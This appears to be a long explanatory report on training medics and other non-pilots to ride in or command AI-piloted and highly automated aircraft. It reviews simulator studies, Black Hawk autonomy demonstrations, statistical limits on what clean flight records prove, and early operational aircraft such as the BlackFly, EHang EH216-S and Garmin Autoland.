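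Sliding sideways was hard in the helicopter-style layout because the stick sets a bank angle, so the person has to bank the opposite way to stop. In the airplane-style layout, the stick sets a sideways speed, so centering it stops the aircraft. For someone with ten minutes of practice, a control that stops the aircraft when released is clearly better. This kind of help can still fail, though. Two participants felt that the automatic position hold was correcting against them, and one non-pilot kept it from engaging by making small alternating movements of the stick.

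Participants could complete a task without flying it accurately. During the sideways slide with the airplane-style layout, all 14 participants with flying experience always stayed within the looser of the two limits on drifting forward or back. So did five of the seven non-pilots, but the other two were outside it for 23% and 37% of the time. With the helicopter-style layout, one non-pilot was outside it for 65% of the time and a pilot with 214 hours in command for 59%. An instructor with 755 hours circled the pole less accurately with that layout than any non-pilot. The groups' accuracy overlapped considerably, but an aircraft that may have to land on a hospital roof needs a design that works for the worst non-pilot, and one non-pilot in Chakraborty and colleagues' study struggled in both simulators.

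### Two hours with an instructor

The US Air Force gave beginners more time and a teacher. In *eVTOL Flight*, Emerson, Rizzardo and colleagues (2023) studied over 70 participants, comparing people with no flight hours to pilots with more than 300. Each person used either a semi-automated or a highly automated eVTOL simulator. After a short introduction, they flew the same scripted route four times over about two hours.

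*Automation and Augmentation on Human Performance in eVTOL Flight* (Emerson, Osman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same project, describes the training. The route had three hops around a simulated Washington, D.C. On the first flight, an instructor gave each participant whatever individual help they needed. On the second and third, the instructor only read out scripted reminders of speed, heading, height and path. On the fourth, participants heard only air traffic control commands.

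Instructors rated each person's hovering, takeoffs, navigation and landings on a four-point scale. Experienced pilots flew better overall, but the beginners improved along a similar curve and reached about the same level as the pilots on takeoff in the highly automated aircraft. If beginners start lower and improve at the same rate, though, they are still behind after two hours.

Two leaders of the study, Don Haley and Steve Ellis, discussed it in an Air University podcast, *Training the Next Generation of Pilots*. Haley said that automation raised the level people started from but didn't change their learning curves, and that it helped those with poorer hand-eye coordination. The host had tried one of the simulators and found it "incredibly difficult". Ellis limited the result to "stick and rudder skills", which exclude talking to air traffic control and the judgment that pilots call airmanship.

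### Slowing down to land

The change from forward flight to a hover caused trouble in all of these studies. A winged eVTOL gets its lift from its wings in forward flight and from its rotors in a hover, and the same control may do different things in the two modes. At Auburn, several participants struggled to slow down and descend at the same time.

Experienced pilots had this problem too. Emerson and colleagues analyzed the flights of ten airplane pilots who averaged more than 3,500 flight hours. On their first flight in the semi-automated simulator, the pilots had to speed up again during 11 of 15 approaches, typically because they realized too late that the controls now worked differently. On their fourth flight, they still had to do so during 9 of 15.

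*Piloted Simulation Assessment of Minimum-Energy Transition Control Strategies*, a European Rotorcraft Forum paper by Kang, Lu and colleagues, studied this change on its own in a simulator at Cranfield University. The 12 participants were five people who had never used a flight simulator, five experienced simulator users and two airplane pilots. After a 15-minute briefing and 30 minutes of practice, they sped up from a hover to 105 knots and slowed down again, trying to use as little energy as possible. On some attempts, a cue on the display showed the target acceleration.

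With the cue, 92% met the stricter performance standard in both directions. Without it, 66% met the standard when speeding up and 42% when slowing down. In a group of 12, that is 11, eight and five people, so the cue made a difference of only three people when speeding up. The effect was larger when slowing down because the control system automatically changed what the stick did near the hover, and some people who were still pulling back to brake were then commanding the aircraft to fly backward. Kang and colleagues suggest letting the person choose when to switch modes, which might reduce the confusion but would also give a beginner one more thing to remember.

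Participants looked at the cue far more than at the altitude indicator or the view outside, and the researchers warn that they could lose awareness of terrain and other traffic. To address this, the researchers propose sounds and a head-up display, which shows information in the pilot's view of the outside. Participants rated their workload lowest on the NASA-TLX when they had the cue, but they also blinked more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

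This was also a much smaller job than flying. An autopilot held the height and participants didn't need to steer left or right, so they mainly had to push and pull one stick to match a mark on a screen. Software that can calculate where to put the mark could usually follow it too. A beginner would be more useful when the software can't provide good guidance, but the beginners at Cranfield had the most trouble in those situations.

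### Whether a medic should learn to steer

None of these studies tested how beginners handle a failure. Chakraborty says in *Piloted Simulation Based Assessment of Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility* that the Auburn flights took place in calm air and good visibility with everything working. The Cranfield tasks included no failures. The Air Force study covered only basic flying, and Ellis said emergency procedures for eVTOLs remain a gap "because nobody knows what those look like yet".

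This weakens the case for steering lessons, because the medic would only steer if something had already gone wrong. Simplified controls work through the aircraft's flight computer, so if that computer fails, they will no longer behave as they did in training and may not work at all. Lessons could help if the AI pilot's decision-making failed while the flight computer kept working. But then a simple backup program could fly to a known landing site, which would be safer than relying on someone who last touched the controls in a simulator, and would let the medic keep caring for the infant.

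A medic who took two hours of lessons could also lose the flying skill without practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. The lessons would also make the medic easier to blame for a crash, as the person aboard who had "learned to fly". For most aircraft with an AI pilot, steering lessons therefore look like a poor use of a medic's training time. The exception would be a design that depends on someone aboard taking the controls, and its makers would need far better evidence than these studies provide.

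### Learning what the AI pilot will do

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of introducing people to an AI-controlled aircraft. Sixty Georgia Tech students and staff, all with some video game experience, searched a map for targets in four rounds of four minutes. Each participant steered one simulated aircraft by clicking on the map, while software that followed fixed rules flew a second one beside it. The task was therefore closer to commanding a drone than to riding in an aircraft flown by software, and a software mistake did not directly endanger the participant's own aircraft.

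Before the four rounds, one group of 20 read a six-page document about how the software chose its route, what it was good and bad at, and how it made decisions. Another group had a practice round with the AI aircraft. The control group learned only that the aircraft would help and how to give it commands. The groups that didn't practice with the AI aircraft had a practice round with their own aircraft.

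Participants could leave the AI aircraft in automatic mode, give it priorities such as a part of the map to search, or take over and send it to a particular point. Identifying a target was safe, but identifying its weapons required flying within their range. The AI aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's own, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work.

In interviews afterwards, 23 people said it helped to know how the software chose its targets and route, because they could then predict what it would do. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, which helped them decide how to divide the work. Most saw no use for the formulas behind its decisions, which were too complicated to apply during a round.

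Reading the document made people cautious. They tended to leave all the weapon identification to the AI aircraft and keep their own aircraft out of danger. They also used automatic mode less and took direct control more than the other groups. Six people in the reading and control groups said they were reluctant to use automatic mode because they did not understand it and would not risk trying it in a round that counted. The people who had practiced with the AI aircraft had already tried automatic mode when nothing was at stake, so they were more willing to use it, especially in the first two rounds.

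Neither reading nor practice raised scores. The averages were 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practiced and 1,275 for the control group. Bowers and colleagues argue that caution kept many readers from reaching high scores. Finding every target and taking no damage earned about 1,300 points. To score higher, participants had to finish early, which meant risking their own aircraft because the AI aircraft could not identify all the weapons in time without help. Many who took that risk lost more points from damage than they gained. The readers' scores varied less (a standard deviation of 140, against 253 and 236), but not significantly so. With a patient aboard, reliably scoring about 1,300 is better than risking damage for a higher score, so the caution that the researchers treat as a drawback of reading would be an advantage on an ambulance flight.

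The reluctance to try automatic mode is more worrying, because a medic who has only read about an abort command may hesitate to use it over a real landing zone.

The benefits of an introduction also came early. The readers and those who had practiced were quicker to send the AI aircraft after weapons, but the control group had begun to do the same by the later rounds. Eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. A slow start loses only a few points in a game, but on an ambulance flight the medic's first few minutes with the AI pilot may be the most important.

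### How well people understood it

After the last round, participants took a three-question quiz on what the AI aircraft would do in particular situations. The readers averaged 1.85, those who had practiced 1.84, and the control group 1.50. The groups' scores did not differ significantly. The published example question offers two answers. If the others did too, guessing would average 1.5, so the control group did no better than chance and the other groups only slightly better.

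In automatic mode, the aircraft concentrated on one quarter of the map only if that quarter held at least seven more unknown targets than any other. One question described a lead of six, and only 45% of the readers got it right, although the six pages covered how the software made its decisions. A medic is no more likely to remember that an AI pilot will not divert below a certain battery level, so the aircraft should display such limits when they apply.

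General knowledge of AI did not reliably help. Among the people who had read the document or practiced, those with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz and those without it averaged 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced people relied on assumptions about how AI software usually behaves. Some people without AI experience wrongly assumed that all machine-learning systems keep learning as they operate. A medic who believed this might expect the AI pilot to have learned from missing an obstacle the week before.

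Seven participants sent the AI aircraft so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. A medic who did the same would neglect the patient. Training should therefore include practice in leaving the AI pilot alone when it is flying correctly and a patient needs attention.

The researchers recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation. This is sensible, but they did not test the combination. People who had practiced with the AI aircraft reported more effort and frustration after the four rounds than the other groups did, which the researchers had not predicted.

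### Showing people instead of teaching them

A display can explain some of the AI pilot's behavior when the person needs to know about it. According to Georgia Tech's summary of Agbeyibor's dissertation, the displays in his experiment with several AI-controlled aircraft were based on a model called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency. Under this model, the person should be able to understand the software's actions, plans, reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainties. These match the three parts of situation awareness quite closely. On the medic's flight, the screen might show that the aircraft is diverting to the second hospital because of wind at the first, that it will land in nine minutes, and that its cameras have not yet confirmed that the landing zone is clear.

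The summary does not give the number of participants or how much this information improved performance and teamwork. It also does not separate the effect of showing plans from that of showing reasons or uncertainty. A designer needs to know which of these helped, because a medic has less time to read than a surveillance analyst.

Showing the plan all the time is probably best, since it takes one line. Reasons seem to matter most when the plan changes or the AI pilot refuses a request, since unexplained refusals frustrated the earlier surveillance participants. Uncertainty is worth showing when the medic can do something about it, such as looking out of the window at the landing zone. Anything more could keep the medic looking at the screen, as the cue did at Cranfield.

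### A minimum syllabus

For a medic with no flight controls, the evidence points to a short course made up of the following:

- a page or two on how the AI pilot chooses a route and landing site, what it does well and what its sensors can miss, without formulas
- a complete normal flight in a simulator, including the steepest approach and the widest turn that the medic should expect
- free practice with every command, including requests that the AI pilot refuses
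- several failures while caring for a simulated patient, at least one of them with no alarm
- a test in which the medic predicts what the AI pilot will do next in unfamiliar situations

The familiarization experiment supports including the page of information and the free practice. The normal flight is included because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a monitor has to know what correct behavior looks like. The silent failure is based on the surveillance aircraft that flew into weapons range. The final test is needed because people can use the software for four rounds and still predict its behavior little better than by guessing.

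The studies provide less evidence on how long this should take. Six pages or a single practice round changed how people used the AI aircraft, and a soldier needed less than an hour of training to command a self-flying helicopter in a demonstration. US air ambulance operators can already give medical crews eight hours of training in place of preflight briefings, which should be enough time for all five items. Haley and Ellis favor judging trainees by what they can do, which makes sense here too. A medic who cannot predict the AI pilot's behavior after three hours needs more practice, regardless of the schedule.

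Air taxi passengers will not take any course, so the aircraft has to be safe even if nobody aboard has learned more than how to fasten a seat belt and call for help.

### Forgetting, rare failures and fear

None of these studies retested participants months later to see what they remembered. Forgetting is a bigger problem for emergency skills because ordinary flights give people so little chance to use them. If a fault that requires the medic to act occurred once in every 1,000 flights, a medic who flies twice a month would meet it about once in 42 years. Nearly all of that medic's practice would have to come from training. Years of flights on which trusting the AI pilot was the right thing to do could also teach people not to check it, even if they passed every test at the end of the course.

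Participants were also never in real danger. The Auburn and Cranfield simulators did not move, so participants never felt the aircraft drop or brake. In the familiarization experiment, the worst outcome was losing points and perhaps a bonus. Fear might make a medic forget the one command they need. Haley said that "to teach airmanship, you have to be in the air", and people may also need to be in the air to learn to stay calm when an aircraft with no pilot does something unexpected.

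Researchers could study forgetting fairly easily by bringing trained medics back after six months, giving them no refresher, and introducing a fault without warning. Comparing medics who had read a document, practiced, or done both would also show whether the recommended combination is worth the extra time.

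## Demonstration flights commanded by people without pilot training

In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot commanded a Black Hawk helicopter from a tablet after less than an hour of training. The flights took place in Michigan during a military exercise, Northern Strike 25-2. The helicopter is optionally piloted, meaning that either pilots in the cockpit or its own software can fly it. Sikorsky, the part of Lockheed Martin that makes Black Hawks, developed the software, MATRIX, with support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

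### The flights in Michigan

The company's own account is Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). In the first exercise, the sergeant used the tablet aboard a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron to plan a supply mission and send the cargo to a place 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. He then had the helicopter fly oval circuits over the lake while soldiers aboard made two parachute drops from different altitudes.

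In the second exercise, the helicopter hovered while soldiers hooked a 2,900-pound water tank beneath it. In the third, it made six similar pickups of rocket launch tubes. A soldier aboard then commanded a simulated medical evacuation. The helicopter landed at an unprepared site, tail to tail with a piloted Black Hawk, which took the patient aboard. Lockheed Martin calls this person "an untrained soldier", so it may not have been the sergeant.

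Of these flights, the evacuation is the most like the medic's situation, because someone without pilot training commanded the helicopter from inside it. But Lockheed Martin does not say whether that soldier also had to look after the patient, which was the hard part for the medics at Georgia Tech. It also does not give workload ratings, response times or errors for any of the flights.

In the parachute drops, by contrast, the soldiers aboard had their own job to do and somebody elsewhere commanded the helicopter. An ambulance could work the same way. The medic would only treat the patient, and a supervisor on the ground would command the aircraft. That would remove much of the conflict between the two jobs, as long as the data link worked and the supervisor knew what the patient needed.

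### Who was in the cockpit

Published accounts of the test pilots' part in these flights disagree. Lockheed Martin says a soldier controlled the helicopter "instead of a trained test pilot or engineer". This tells us who gave the commands, but Lockheed Martin does not mention who was in the cockpit. Army Recognition's *Non-Pilot U.S. Army Sergeant Flies Autonomous Black Hawk…* (2025) goes further and reports that no test pilots or engineers were in the loop. The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025) says it is unclear whether safety pilots were aboard.

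TWZ's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test…*, which draws on an interview with two Sikorsky managers, reports that a safety pilot was aboard for every flight. A Sikorsky photograph shows a safety pilot in the cockpit and another person in the main cabin. The exercise took place in airspace managed by the FAA, where strict rules limit flights with nobody aboard.

Army Recognition's wording could be literally true, because a safety pilot who watches and may intervene is on the loop rather than in it. Most readers would still picture an empty cockpit. Lockheed Martin says the soldiers attached the water tank without pilot intervention, but it does not say this about the other flights. A count of how often the safety pilot took over, or was about to, would be more useful than the company's list of firsts.

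Sikorsky can fly this helicopter with the cockpit empty. DARPA (2026) describes a 2022 flight as the first by a Black Hawk with nobody aboard. The flight covered a whole mission, from preflight checks to landing, and included simulated system failures. The company has also flown with soldiers in the cabin, but with a pilot in front. The medic's flight would combine an occupied cabin with an empty cockpit. When TWZ asked about plans to demonstrate airdrops that way, Ramsey Bentley, who develops new business for Sikorsky's advanced programs, said it was "a customer decision".

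### Earlier and later flights

People without pilot training had commanded Sikorsky's helicopters before. In 2018, one of them operated a modified S-76B, a commercial helicopter, for almost an hour after 45 minutes of training. Test pilots were aboard for safety, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)*. In October 2024, Stephanie Hill, the president of the Lockheed Martin division that includes Sikorsky, commanded a Black Hawk in Connecticut from a conference in Washington, D.C., about 300 miles away. The helicopter took off, hovered, flew a circuit and landed. Safety pilots were in the cockpit, according to Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* (2024).

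The Michigan flights added harder tasks and an operator from outside the company. Since then, publicity has continued alongside more serious testing. In November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, plotted a route on a touch screen for a Black Hawk more than 250 miles away (Lopez, 2025, *DARPA at Heart of America's Strategic Advantage*). In March 2026, the Army received its own optionally piloted Black Hawk. Test pilots and engineers are due to test it (U.S. Army, 2026, *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk*), so those tests will provide little evidence about operators without such training.

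Airbus also flew five demonstrations of an automated Lakota helicopter for the Army. *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls.

On November 19, 2026, Near Earth Autonomy flew a Black Hawk with different software, called Captain, at an airport in Tennessee. Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*, reports that operators on the ground ordered it to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away. The helicopter followed the terrain at 300 feet, detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Near Earth Autonomy's *Press Releases* (2026) says the mission changes in flight happened "under remote operator supervision" but doesn't say whether the operators were pilots.

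The medic's aircraft would need to check the landing area if an unmarked obstacle blocked its landing zone. But one successful exercise doesn't show how often the sensors miss obstacles, or whether they would detect a thin wire above a hospital roof in the rain.

Some demonstrations do not test the sensors. In Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps*, a team from a Marine Corps program used a tablet to send an S-76 through a course of virtual obstacles. This is a sensible way to start, and it shows that the software can plan a path around obstacles it knows about.

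### What commanding by tablet involves

The person with the tablet sets goals, and the software plans how to meet them. In a typical supply mission that Bentley described to TWZ, someone who is not a pilot walks up to a parked helicopter, starts it and loads a mission. The software runs the preflight checks, takes off and flies the route, avoiding obstacles. At the destination, a second operator can take command and unload the cargo.

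An operator can plan the route in advance or in the field, and change it during the flight. The operator can also give commands for particular jobs, such as flying to a point and hovering there at a set height. The helicopter can continue its mission without constant contact with anyone. Lockheed Martin says MATRIX can carry out emergency procedures itself.

Bentley said that pilots need years to learn to hover over a load they can't see beneath the helicopter. An operator with the tablet requests a 10-foot hover, and the software holds it. "It really takes an operator, not a pilot," Bentley told TWZ. This explains how an hour of training could be enough for the sergeant, though it taught him only to give commands. None of the published accounts mentions an aircraft emergency during the exercise, so we don't know what he would have done if the helicopter had rejected a command or stopped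 in the wrong place.

Bentley also said that an operator on the ground can see the helicopter from outside, which helps when it is hovering over a load. A medic in the cabin doesn't have that view, so someone standing at the hospital's landing pad could better judge whether the pad is clear. The system may already allow for this. In the 2018 tests, a person on the ground could give directions by tablet during simulated casualty pickups, and the computer mediated between those directions and the ones from people aboard. For an ambulance, the designer would have to decide in advance what happens if the person on the ground and the medic disagree. A command to stop a descent should probably take priority, whoever gives it, unless the aircraft has too little fuel to try again.

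Sikorsky described MATRIX in 2018 as conventional automation without machine learning. Igor Cherepinsky, then its autonomy director, told reporters that the company deliberately used "deterministic" software, which always produces the same output from the same input. This makes the software easier to certify and its behavior easier to teach.

However, other companies can add their own programs to MATRIX. In April 2025, software from the company Rain located a fire with the helicopter's infrared camera, chose an approach, and commanded the flight and the release of water. An operator who had learned how MATRIX behaves would also need to learn how the added program behaves, and an hour might not be enough to learn both.

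### Two airplanes that fly themselves

The longest demonstration so far is Joby Aviation's crossing of the United States in September 2026. Joby, a Californian air taxi developer, used a modified Cessna Caravan, a single-engine airplane that often carries cargo. TechSpot's *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (2026) reports that the automation handled taxiing, takeoffs, landings and route changes. The airplane flew through busy airspace around Phoenix, changed course to avoid thunderstorms, and stopped in Texas and South Carolina on its way to the North Carolina coast. A safety pilot was aboard, but Joby says the pilot did not help operate the aircraft.

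This is evidence about the automation, since the person aboard was a pilot. It is better evidence than repeated circuits of one airfield, because the weather and traffic changed along the way. A pilot can contribute without touching the controls, by talking to air traffic control or deciding that a storm is too close. TechSpot does not report who did those jobs, and a medic could not easily do them.

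In October 2026, another company, Reliable Robotics, began flying its own automated Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport, which handles civilian and military traffic. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, reports that the airplane taxied, took off and landed autonomously. These flights also tested the automation rather than anyone's ability to work with it. They are part of a three-year federal program that collects data to help the FAA write certification standards. If the FAA publishes how often pilots had to take over, those figures will be more useful than a company's announcement that a flight went well.

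Both airplanes land on runways, which are long, flat and marked on charts. Air ambulances may have to land on roads or roofs, so success with a Caravan applies to them only partly.

### How much a clean record proves

The sergeant's missions show that a person without pilot training can direct a Black Hawk, and a single flight would have been enough to show this. Showing that it can be done reliably takes far more flights, and a simple calculation called the *rule of three* gives a rough idea of how many.

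Suppose that each flight has the same probability *p* of failure, and that the flights are independent. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were above this limit, *n* flights in a row without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call this a 95% confidence limit.

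| Flights without a failure | Exact limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The approximation is poor for a handful of flights and very good from 100 upward. Airbus's five demonstrations alone are compatible with software that needs rescuing on almost half its flights. That figure is surely too pessimistic, since Airbus also has evidence from simulations and ground tests. The limit is the highest rate compatible with the flights alone, and the real rate may be much lower.

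Even after a hundred flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. An ambulance service with that failure rate would have roughly one failure a week if it made five flights a day.

Passenger aircraft must meet a much higher standard. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic system failure on an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three, counting hours instead of flights, would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

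To certify an airliner, engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts and build in backups. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But two computers running the same faulty program are not independent, because the same fault can make both fail at once. Demonstration flights can expose a mistake in such a calculation, but they can't replace it.

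Sikorsky's record is also hard to put into the formula, because the company doesn't say how many failures there were or how many of the flight hours had a pilot at the controls. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) says that company and Army aviators tested the optionally piloted Black Hawk over "hundreds of flight hours". If that meant 500 hours without a failure, the limit would be about one failure in 170 hours.

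Mike Baran, a chief engineer at Sikorsky, told TWZ that the company keeps improving the software using feedback from events like Northern Strike. Flights with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one, because an update can introduce new faults.

### Counting people and emergencies

The rule also applies to the people giving commands. If one sergeant flew 100 perfect missions, that would show that he could do it but very little about whether the next sergeant could. Three identified people without pilot training each succeeded in the 2018, 2024 and Michigan demonstrations. Even if they had been a random sample doing the same task, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 63%, so more than half of such people might fail. They were not a random sample, and one was an executive of the company, which had a strong incentive to make sure her flight went well.

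Ordinary flights are also a slow way to learn about emergencies. If, as before, a problem requiring the medic to act comes up on one flight in 1,000, a hundred demonstration flights would have about a 90% chance of including no such problem. In that case, we would learn nothing from a perfect record about how medics handle one.

Testers can learn much more by staging the problem. If 100 different medics each faced it once and all of them coped, the 3% limit would apply to the share of emergencies that medics fail to handle. Since these emergencies arise on an estimated one flight in 1,000, a medic's failure to cope would endanger at most about 3 flights in 100,000. Establishing the same limit through ordinary flying would take 100,000 flights without such a failure. This works only if the staged problem resembles the real one and the estimate of one in 1,000 is about right.

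The 2022 Black Hawk flight included simulated failures, with nobody aboard to respond to them. Sikorsky could repeat these failures with a medic and a simulated patient in the cabin and a safety pilot in the cockpit. The pilot would say nothing unless the helicopter was in real danger, and every takeover by the pilot would count as a failure. The medic would feel the aircraft move.

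## Aircraft already used by people without a pilot licence

On June 27, 2026, Quinn Reece, a paramedic without a pilot's license, flew to an emergency call in Hyde County, North Carolina, in a single-seat aircraft with no room for a safety pilot. In China, people can buy tickets for sightseeing flights on a pilotless aircraft. More than 2,500 small airplanes have a button that a passenger can press to make the airplane land itself. Such use can reveal things that a planned demonstration can't, but most accounts of it come from the companies that make or operate the aircraft.

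### A paramedic who flies to her patients

Reece flew a BlackFly, an electric aircraft from the Californian company Pivotal. Huber (2026), in *Reported US 1st*, describes its controls as fly-by-wire, meaning a computer turns the pilot's control movements into commands for the motors. This is conventional automation that makes steering easier, like the simplified controls in the Auburn simulators. There was no AI pilot, so Reece had to fly the aircraft and land it safely between the obstacles around each site.

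Reece could give the flying her full attention because she had no patient aboard. The BlackFly carries at most 200 pounds including the pilot, so a 150-pound pilot can bring up to 50 pounds of equipment. Reece took a cardiac monitor, airway supplies and a response bag. Each flight to a patient took less than eight minutes. The aircraft can fly for about 20 minutes, so it couldn't reach a patient more than ten minutes away and return on one charge. A full recharge takes 75 minutes.

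The project's partners, including Pivotal, announced the results jointly. Their main claim, as reported by AIN (2026), is that Reece reached one patient about 20 minutes before the ground ambulance. Axios' *Forget air taxis. Meet the flying medic* adds that both patients had good outcomes, according to the county's emergency services chief. The time saved is plausible in a large, swampy county with few people, but two patients are too few to show that arriving sooner changed their outcomes. After two safe missions, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 78% on the failure rate.

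Training time depends on what the person must be ready for. Pivotal trains all its customers with virtual reality and moving seats, and TechSpot's *How ultralight eVTOLs are bringing personal flight closer than ever* reports the company's claim that most people can learn to operate the aircraft in a few days. Hyde County's preparations lasted months and included 300 practice sorties, and Reece trained in the real aircraft as well as the simulator. She told Huber that both landing sites were tight and full of obstacles, but that her training sites had been "a lot harder".

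A few days of training may well be enough for flying around an empty field in calm weather. Landing in a stranger's yard probably takes training closer to the county's program, though nobody has tested how much of that program was necessary. The 300 practice sorties could also be better evidence about safety than the two emergency calls. If all 300 went well, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1%, but Huber doesn't report how many went wrong.

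US rules let private owners fly a BlackFly without a license because it counts as an ultralight. Those rules, known as Part 103, cover very light single-seat aircraft and allow flying only for sport or recreation, which rules out an ambulance service. Hyde County instead operated the BlackFly as a public aircraft. Under that arrangement, a government agency is responsible for its pilots' qualifications and can certify their competence itself. A private ambulance company could not copy the project just by buying a BlackFly.

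### Accidents in small electric aircraft

Aviation Week's *NTSB Reports Reveal Challenges In Developing Safe eVTOLs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that control system flaws had contributed to crashes of three eVTOL prototypes. One was a Kitty Hawk Heaviside 2, on a test flight in October 2019 with nobody aboard. About ten minutes into the flight, at 2,000 feet, the aircraft exceeded several of its flight computer's limits. A pilot on the ground took control, sensed that the aircraft was not responding properly, and chose to make a conventional landing, which badly damaged the aircraft.

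That pilot had to recognize the problem from the aircraft's behavior and then change the plan. Someone with a few days of training probably could not do the same, especially if the fault also affected the simplified controls.

Losing a motor is much easier to design for. LIFT Aircraft's single-seat Hexa has 18 motors, and one of its power units failed during a public flight at the Osaka World Expo. Aviation Week's *LIFT Hexa Episode Highlights Risk Of eVTOL Public Demos* reports that the aircraft stayed under control and landed normally. Two halves of a plastic cover, weighing 80 grams each, fell off, and the company says they posed no risk to spectators. The episode is good evidence that spare motors work, but it doesn't show how the aircraft would handle a software fault, which could affect every motor at once.

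The BlackFly also has a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *BlackFly In Ballistic Chute Test* describes a test in which the parachute opened while the aircraft was hovering at 400 feet, and the aircraft landed softly. A parachute needs some height to open, and Reece would have been much lower than 400 feet at the end of each approach.

Parachutes of this kind have a long record on ordinary light airplanes. The manufacturer Cirrus credits its parachute with saving 270 lives since the first real deployment in 2002, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. This figure, too, comes from the manufacturer, and some of those pilots might have landed safely without the parachute, but it covers more than two decades of ordinary flying.

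### Air taxis with no pilot

The Chinese company EHang makes the EH216-S, a small aircraft with 16 propellers and room for two passengers. eVTOL News' *EHang EH216-S (production model)* lists a cruising speed of 100 km/h, a range of 35 km and a flight time of 21 minutes. Flying 35 km at that speed takes the full 21 minutes, so practical trips have to be shorter to leave a reserve for a detour or a delayed landing.

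Passengers have no flight controls, and staff in a ground control center monitor the flight. In an emergency, the passengers' role is close to that of airline passengers, but there is no cabin crew to calm them or tell them how to brace. Ground staff would have to do that by voice over the data link, so the link is important even when the aircraft can fly without it.

The EH216-S holds several certificates, which cover different things:

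- A *type certificate* means that the regulator has approved the design. The Civil Aviation Administration of China issued this one in October 2023.
- A *production certificate* means that the factory can build the aircraft to that design.
- An *airworthiness certificate* means that an individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. EHang says that its certificate was the first in the world for a pilotless passenger eVTOL.
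- An *air operator certificate* allows a company to run flights. By April 2025, two companies had one, EHang General Aviation in Guangzhou and HeYi Aviation in Hefei, and FLYING Magazine reported that customers in both cities could buy tickets for sightseeing flights.

The certificates matter because the regulator approved the aircraft for everyday flight with no pilot aboard, not just for a test with somebody ready to step in. But they record what the regulator concluded before the service began, so they can't show how the service has performed since.

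Announcements of first flights are less informative. FLYING Magazine's *EHang Makes World's First Commercial Electric Air Taxi Flight* describes free demonstration flights whose passengers included government officials, so its use of "commercial" is loose. China Daily's *EVTOL made by China's EHang completes demo flight in downtown Shanghai* (2025) reports that in January 2025 EHang made a demonstration flight in downtown Shanghai and began trial runs of sightseeing routes by the Huangpu River. EHang (2026) also announced flights with people aboard at an air show in Tulum, Mexico. These flights show that the aircraft can carry people in several places, but each announcement describes flights that went well.

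Judging the service's safety would require the number of flights with passengers, the number of times ground staff had to intervene, and a full list of accidents and unplanned landings. Companies rarely issue press releases about accidents, so a lack of announcements would not show that the service is safe. A route with 20 flights a day would take only five months to reach 3,000 flights. If none of them had a serious failure, the estimated upper limit on the rate of serious failures would be about one in 1,000 flights.

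Even a good record on sightseeing flights would apply only partly to an air ambulance. A sightseeing operator uses the same landing sites every time and can cancel in bad weather. The medic's aircraft may have to land somewhere new, at night, because the infant can't wait.

### A button that lands the airplane

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed Emergency Autoland for a flight on which the only pilot collapses and the passengers can't fly. It is conventional automation without machine learning. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, written about the first three models to carry it, and several trade publications describe what happens:

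1. A passenger or pilot presses a guarded button. The system can also start itself if it senses erratic flying, or after an automatic emergency descent, when the pilot does not respond.
2. The autopilot levels the wings and holds the speed, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while the software chooses an airport. It considers weather, wind and runway length, prefers airports with a control tower, and only uses those with a published GPS approach.
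3. The system broadcasts a Mayday call. It then waits 25 seconds so that air traffic controllers can move other aircraft, and announces the airport, the runway and the time to landing.
4. The airplane flies to the airport, avoiding known terrain and obstacles and significant weather. It circles if it has to lose height.
5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It stays on the runway, and the system keeps warning other pilots that it is there.

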